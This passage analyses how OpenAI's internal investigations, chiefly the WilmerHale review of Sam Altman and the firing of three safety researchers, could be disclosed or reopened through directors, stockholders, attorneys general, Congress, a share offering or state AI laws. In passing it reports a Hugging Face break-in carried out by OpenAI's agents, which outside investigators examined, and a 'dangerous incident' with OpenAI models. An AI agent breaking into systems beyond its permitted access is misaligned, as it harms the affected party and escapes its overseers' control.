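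| Three OpenAI safety researchers, 2026 | OpenAI | Reportedly its security team | Suspected leaks and the handling of sensitive information | Not disclosed | Short statements without particulars |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | What OpenAI's agents did | OpenAI and the public | A detailed report |

In every investigation of people, the company decided what to release, and it released conclusions or reforms without the evidence behind them. This was true even at DeepMind and OpenAI, which had hired outside lawyers. Most of what the public learned about the DeepMind case and the exit agreements came from reporters, and most of what it learned about Altman's firing came from witnesses in a lawsuit.

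METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in shows that OpenAI can let outsiders examine an embarrassing event and publish what they find. METR and Redwood had only six days of access. Casar, the Texas congressman who later led the House Democrats' letter, pointed out in a follow-up to the company that METR had not settled whether the incident was part of a broader pattern. Even so, readers could see the investigators' reasoning and a list of their unanswered questions, neither of which OpenAI included in its summary of the WilmerHale review.

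Findings about software are much easier to publish than findings about a person, because an AI agent has no privacy to protect and cannot sue for defamation, and investigators do not need to persuade frightened colleagues to talk about it. METR's report is good evidence that OpenAI could tolerate some embarrassment, but weaker evidence that it could have published a similar report about Altman.

### What ordinary confidentiality explains

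Most employers say very little when they dismiss someone, because a detailed public accusation can be unfair to the person and lead to a lawsuit. If the dispute is about leaked designs, describing the leak exactly may disclose them again. OpenAI also had reason to worry about security in autumn 2026. Free Press Journal reports that weeks before the dismissals, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. The company's silence about what the three researchers shared is therefore poor evidence that it invented the charge.

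The three could also have broken legitimate rules while trying to make AI safer. A company would struggle to keep its unreleased designs secret if staff could decide for themselves which outsiders may see them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who said he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups and that there probably should not be one. He withheld judgement on whether the firings were right because he did not know what the three had shared.

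Karl Koch, who helps AI employees report concerns, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals exposed the risks of relying on companies to regulate themselves. His argument applies even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for dismissing the three, because cautious safety staff will talk to outside experts less if they cannot tell which conversations might get them fired.

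Confidentiality explains less about how OpenAI treated the three people it dismissed. Confidentiality did not require OpenAI to hide from Korbak which of his own messages had broken the rules. OpenAI could also have shown the evidence to a retired judge, who could have announced whether it supported the dismissals without describing it. Few employers arrange such a review for ordinary staff, and it would be odd to demand one after every firing, but the case for one is stronger when the people dismissed had been helping outsiders investigate the company.

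It explains even less about Altman. When an employer doesn't say why someone left, the silence usually protects that person's reputation, but the previous board had already publicly accused Altman of a lack of candour.

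## Who could obtain the findings or order a new investigation

OpenAI's directors could publish WilmerHale's findings at any time. Anyone else would need a legal right to the material or a way to pressure the company. The officials with the strongest powers have so far used them on other matters.

### The board

WilmerHale's client was almost certainly OpenAI's nonprofit, because Taylor and Summers were acting as a committee of the nonprofit's board. The nonprofit's current directors control its privilege, so a majority of them could waive it even if Taylor objected. Altman is also a director and would have to stay out of the vote.

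Delaware law also lets each director inspect the corporation's records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's job, and a corporation usually can't assert attorney-client privilege against its own directors. Altman, or a director who joined after the review, could therefore ask for the committee's minutes and any slides the lawyers used. But in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery said that an openly formed special committee may keep its own lawyers' advice from the rest of the board. That exception makes sense for a director under investigation, but it would be an odd reason to refuse a request from Zico Kolter, who joined five months after the review ended.

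The board could ask WilmerHale to write up its findings now, though readers would wonder which parts the lawyers had revised after two more years of press reports and sworn testimony. A narrower account drawn from OpenAI's own records might be more useful. It could state, for example, what Altman told the directors about the Startup Fund and when, without quoting the lawyers.

A new investigation could use the trial testimony, which WilmerHale did not have, and examine what Altman has done since 2024, which may matter more to the board by now. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow says that Altman blames a people-pleasing tendency and a dislike of conflict, and that Altman claims to have at least partly moved past them. One prominent investor told Farrow that the problem had continued, and Farrow describes it as an active concern among OpenAI's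 directors. WilmerHale finished its work in March 2024, so its findings can't resolve that disagreement.

The directors have decent reasons not to reopen the matter. They have watched Altman at work for years, and can ask about any recent incident without hiring a law firm. Announcing an inquiry into him shortly before a share offering could alarm staff and investors even if it found nothing. If they did reopen the matter, Taylor would be badly placed to supervise an inquiry that might criticise his own. Kolter would be a better choice, since he sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's.

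### Stockholders

Farrow pointed out that if OpenAI went public, stockholders could use section 220 of Delaware's corporation law to demand the documents behind the review. Section 220 lets stockholders inspect corporate records for a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to their interest as stockholders. Investigating wrongdoing qualifies if they can show a credible basis for suspecting it. This is a low standard, and the testimony of Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley would probably meet it.

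Stockholders don't have to wait for a public offering, because section 220 also applies to private corporations. OpenAI's for-profit arm became a corporation in October 2025. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a stated public purpose against profit. But startups often make investors and employees waive their inspection rights, and OpenAI may have done so. People who buy shares on a stock exchange normally don't sign such waivers.

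Privilege is the next obstacle, and the leading case on it also involved a company investigating itself. In 2012 The New York Times reported that Walmart's Mexican subsidiary had paid bribes, and that executives had shut down an internal inquiry after handing it to one of the people under suspicion. A union pension fund that owned Walmart shares used section 220 to seek information about how the company had dealt with the allegations, much of which was in the files of Walmart's lawyers.

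In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Indiana Electrical Workers Pension Trust Fund IBEW* (2014), the Delaware Supreme Court made Wal-Mart produce privileged documents. It adopted an exception to privilege from the 1970 federal case *Garner v. Wolfinbarger*, which lets stockholders see a company's legal advice if they show good cause. Judges consider how serious and plausible the claim is, whether the stockholders can identify the documents they want, and whether they could get the information elsewhere. The court stressed that few requests should succeed.

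OpenAI's stockholders could make a similar argument, since they too would be asking how a company had investigated itself. But the Walmart case involved suspected crimes, which are more serious than a chief executive's evasiveness with his directors. OpenAI could also reply that the trial has already made much of the evidence about such evasiveness public. That reply is weaker for the review itself, because the trial revealed almost nothing about how it was conducted.

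Delaware narrowed section 220 in March 2025. Stockholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want "with reasonable particularity", and can usually get only the formal records on a fixed list. For anything else, they must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential. The table applies the new rules to the records that WilmerHale's review may have left.

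| Record | On the 2025 list? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the Special Committee and the board | Yes | OpenAI could black out legal advice |
| Resolutions on Altman's return | Yes | They probably say little about the evidence |
| Slides or outlines that WilmerHale gave the committee | Yes, if they related to a decision it took | Privilege, unless the Walmart exception applies |
| Emails between Taylor and Summers | No | Stockholders would have to prove a special need |
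| WilmerHale's interview notes | No | Work-product protection |

With no written report to request, stockholders would probably learn most from the minutes and slides, although lawyers often keep minutes of sensitive briefings very short. If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent, but that doesn't help when minutes exist and record only that counsel presented its findings.

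For stockholders seeking the findings, ownership of the records may be a bigger problem than privilege. The Special Committee's papers probably belong to the nonprofit, which has no stockholders. Section 220 lets a company's stockholders inspect the records of subsidiaries it controls, but here the nonprofit controls the company.

Stockholders might reply that the company has copies. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the state let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead, gives this some support. A deputy general counsel of the operating company signed it on the nonprofit's behalf, so the two evidently share lawyers. But if the company merely stores its parent's files, it could argue that they are not its own records, and it might well win.

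### The attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have a better claim to the nonprofit's records than any stockholder. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets in the state and can demand their documents and testimony. CalMatters (2025) reported that his office questioned OpenAI in December 2024 about its plans to move assets out of the nonprofit.

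Both offices attached terms to the restructuring in October 2025. Neither set mentions the firing, WilmerHale or any executive's honesty.

Delaware's terms mainly concern control and safety. The nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

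California's agreement comes closer to covering leadership conduct. It requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies and a company audit committee of only independent directors. It also restates the nonprofit directors' duties of loyalty and care. Senior people from the company must be available every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year, to meet Bonta's office and provide timely information about OpenAI's operations. Bonta's staff could ask about the review at any of these meetings. The agreement reserves all the attorney general's rights, so it would not stop the office from opening an investigation.

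Bonta's decision not to object also depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts. In May 2026 a coalition of civic groups argued that evidence from Musk's trial suggested it had not. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the groups asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and to check whether its safeguards against conflicts were working. They did not ask for WilmerHale's findings in their announcement.

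The review would be a weak reason to reopen the restructuring. Bonta was deciding who would control OpenAI and whether the nonprofit was getting a fair price, and Altman's candour with the prior board has little direct bearing on either. The better argument for reopening it is about trust, because according to the agreement, the state relied on information OpenAI had asserted to be true.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, might find it easier to overcome attorney-client privilege than California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In *Riggs National Bank v. Zimmer* (1976), Delaware's Court of Chancery ordered the trustees of a private trust to show its beneficiaries legal advice that the trust had paid for. California's Supreme Court rejected that exception to privilege in 2000. Jennings could argue that the state stands in the beneficiaries' place, but a nonprofit corporation is not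 a private trust, and nobody seems to have tried this argument against a nonprofit like OpenAI.

Competing priorities may hinder a new investigation more than the law does. Negotiating the restructuring terms took more than a year, and critics have since pressed the two offices mostly about safety. In September 2026 the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed how far OpenAI had complied with the terms and argued that the nonprofit must answer for how it handled a dangerous incident with its models. Separately, 42 attorneys general led by New York's Letitia James subpoenaed OpenAI in June about advertising, user data, children and safety policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. If either office investigated Altman's conduct, it would not have to publish its findings.

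### Congress

The House Oversight Committee, chaired by James Comer, is examining possible conflicts of interest around Altman's investments. The main example in Comer's letter of 8 May 2026 was Altman's reported proposal that OpenAI invest about $500 million in the fusion company Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Altman had put $375 million of his own money into Helion in 2021.

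On cross-examination four days later, Musk's lawyer said Altman owned about a third of Helion, a stake worth around $1.6 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. At the proposed valuation, the stake would have been worth roughly $10 billion on paper. Some employees reportedly avoided the Slack channel about the deal because they feared a court might read their messages.

Comer also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the prior board asked Altman to step down partly because it knew so little about his investments. OpenAI's summary of WilmerHale's findings did not mention this. But Comer did not ask for the review, and the letter doesn't name WilmerHale. Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* likewise describes a request about Altman's investments and how they might affect the way he runs OpenAI.

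The committee might get some of the review anyway. It asked for all documents since 2015 relating to OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers. OpenAI announced a stronger policy on the day it published the summary. If WilmerHale recommended that change in writing, the recommendation would seem to fall within the request. Comer set a deadline of 22 May, and neither side appears to have published what OpenAI handed over.

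A letter is only a request, but the committee can issue subpoenas. Congress has long held that attorney-client privilege does not bind it, although committees often respect the privilege. The same committee obtained the engagement letter for the first investigation of Washington's football team. With a similar demand to OpenAI, it could learn what Taylor and Summers originally asked WilmerHale to do.

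Members of the minority party have much less power. In August 2026 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions about its models and wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but they needed the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to make that happen, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). When a new House sits in January 2027, its committees must choose which investigations to continue, so Comer's inquiry could end then.

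### A public share offering

If OpenAI sold shares to the public, it would have to describe its executives, its main risks and its dealings with insiders. It would normally have to disclose about three years of large transactions in which Altman had a material interest. It would also have to outline each executive's last five years of work, which would include the date of the firing in any filing made before November 2028.

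No rule requires a company to publish an old internal investigation. But investors can sue if a prospectus misleads them by leaving out something important. If OpenAI told them that an independent review had supported Altman, and the lawyers had told Taylor and Summers that he misled the board, OpenAI could have to pay damages for leaving that out. OpenAI's safest course may be to describe the firing briefly and not mention the review.

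The banks selling the shares can ask questions in private. They share liability for a misleading prospectus unless they investigate reasonably, so their lawyers will probably want to know what WilmerHale found. Taylor could answer, though this would put OpenAI's legal privilege at some risk. The banks could also decide that they had already learned enough from the trial testimony.

Ten state attorneys general have asked the SEC to press OpenAI about its leadership. Led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, they urged the agency on 12 May 2026 to scrutinise the company's filings, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering*. In their letter, they accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", as quoted in the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They wrote partly on behalf of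 state pension funds, which might come to own the shares. SEC staff can send a company written questions about a draft prospectus, and the agency normally publishes the correspondence after the offering.

None of this will happen soon. The finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that OpenAI would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, having lowered its September target of $30 billion because too few investors were interested. A private investor considering an investment of that size could require a briefing on the review before investing, without going to court.

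### State AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws gives anyone a right to see an internal investigation of an executive.

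SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. The rule seems aimed at statements to the public and regulators, so it probably would not cover a chief executive who misinformed his own directors in private.

The law's whistleblower rules are more relevant. A large developer must give employees who work on serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and must pass the reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person. An employee who knew that Altman had given the board false information about a dangerous model could alert the other directors anonymously, without going through him. McCauley's informant had to do this in person, in a corridor. The law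 would not help an employee who thought Altman had lied about a colleague or about who owned the Startup Fund.

The Illinois audits could expose some similar problems. If a company's framework promised that its board would receive accurate safety reports, an auditor could compare those reports with the test results. But the auditor would be checking safety commitments and would have no reason to ask whether the chief executive was honest about anything else.

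### Terms for the next investigation

OpenAI could set the terms of any future inquiry into its leaders now, while there is no accused executive to bargain with. The simplest change would be to promise, before the lawyers start, to publish the findings, as the National Football League did for its second investigation of the Washington team. The board couldn't then easily withhold the findings if they were bad. However, witnesses would be more guarded and the risk of defamation suits would be greater.

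A more modest rule would require a written report for the nonprofit's files but not its publication, and accept the risk that the report could leak or a court could order its disclosure. OpenAI could also have one team write a factual account for release while another advised the board in confidence. The retailer Target ran two investigations after its 2013 data breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one to help its lawyers, and a federal court largely upheld privilege over the second. OpenAI would have to pay both teams, some witnesses would be interviewed twice, and opponents would look for differences between their two sets of answers.

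Letting an outsider choose the investigator would best address the complaint that Altman helped pick the people who oversaw his review. American bankruptcy law already provides for this. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, an appeals court ruled in January 2024 that the law required an independent examiner, although FTX's new managers had argued that one would duplicate their work at creditors' expense. A Justice Department official chose the examiner, who produced a public report within months.

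California's agreement with OpenAI contains a limited version of this arrangement. For certain major transactions, the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. Extending that to serious allegations against a chief executive would give the investigator a client other than the company. But OpenAI could no longer count on privilege for what its employees told the investigator, so its lawyers would probably advise them to say as little as possible. Attorneys general in both states are also elected, and some would be more eager to investigate a famous chief executive than the evidence justified.
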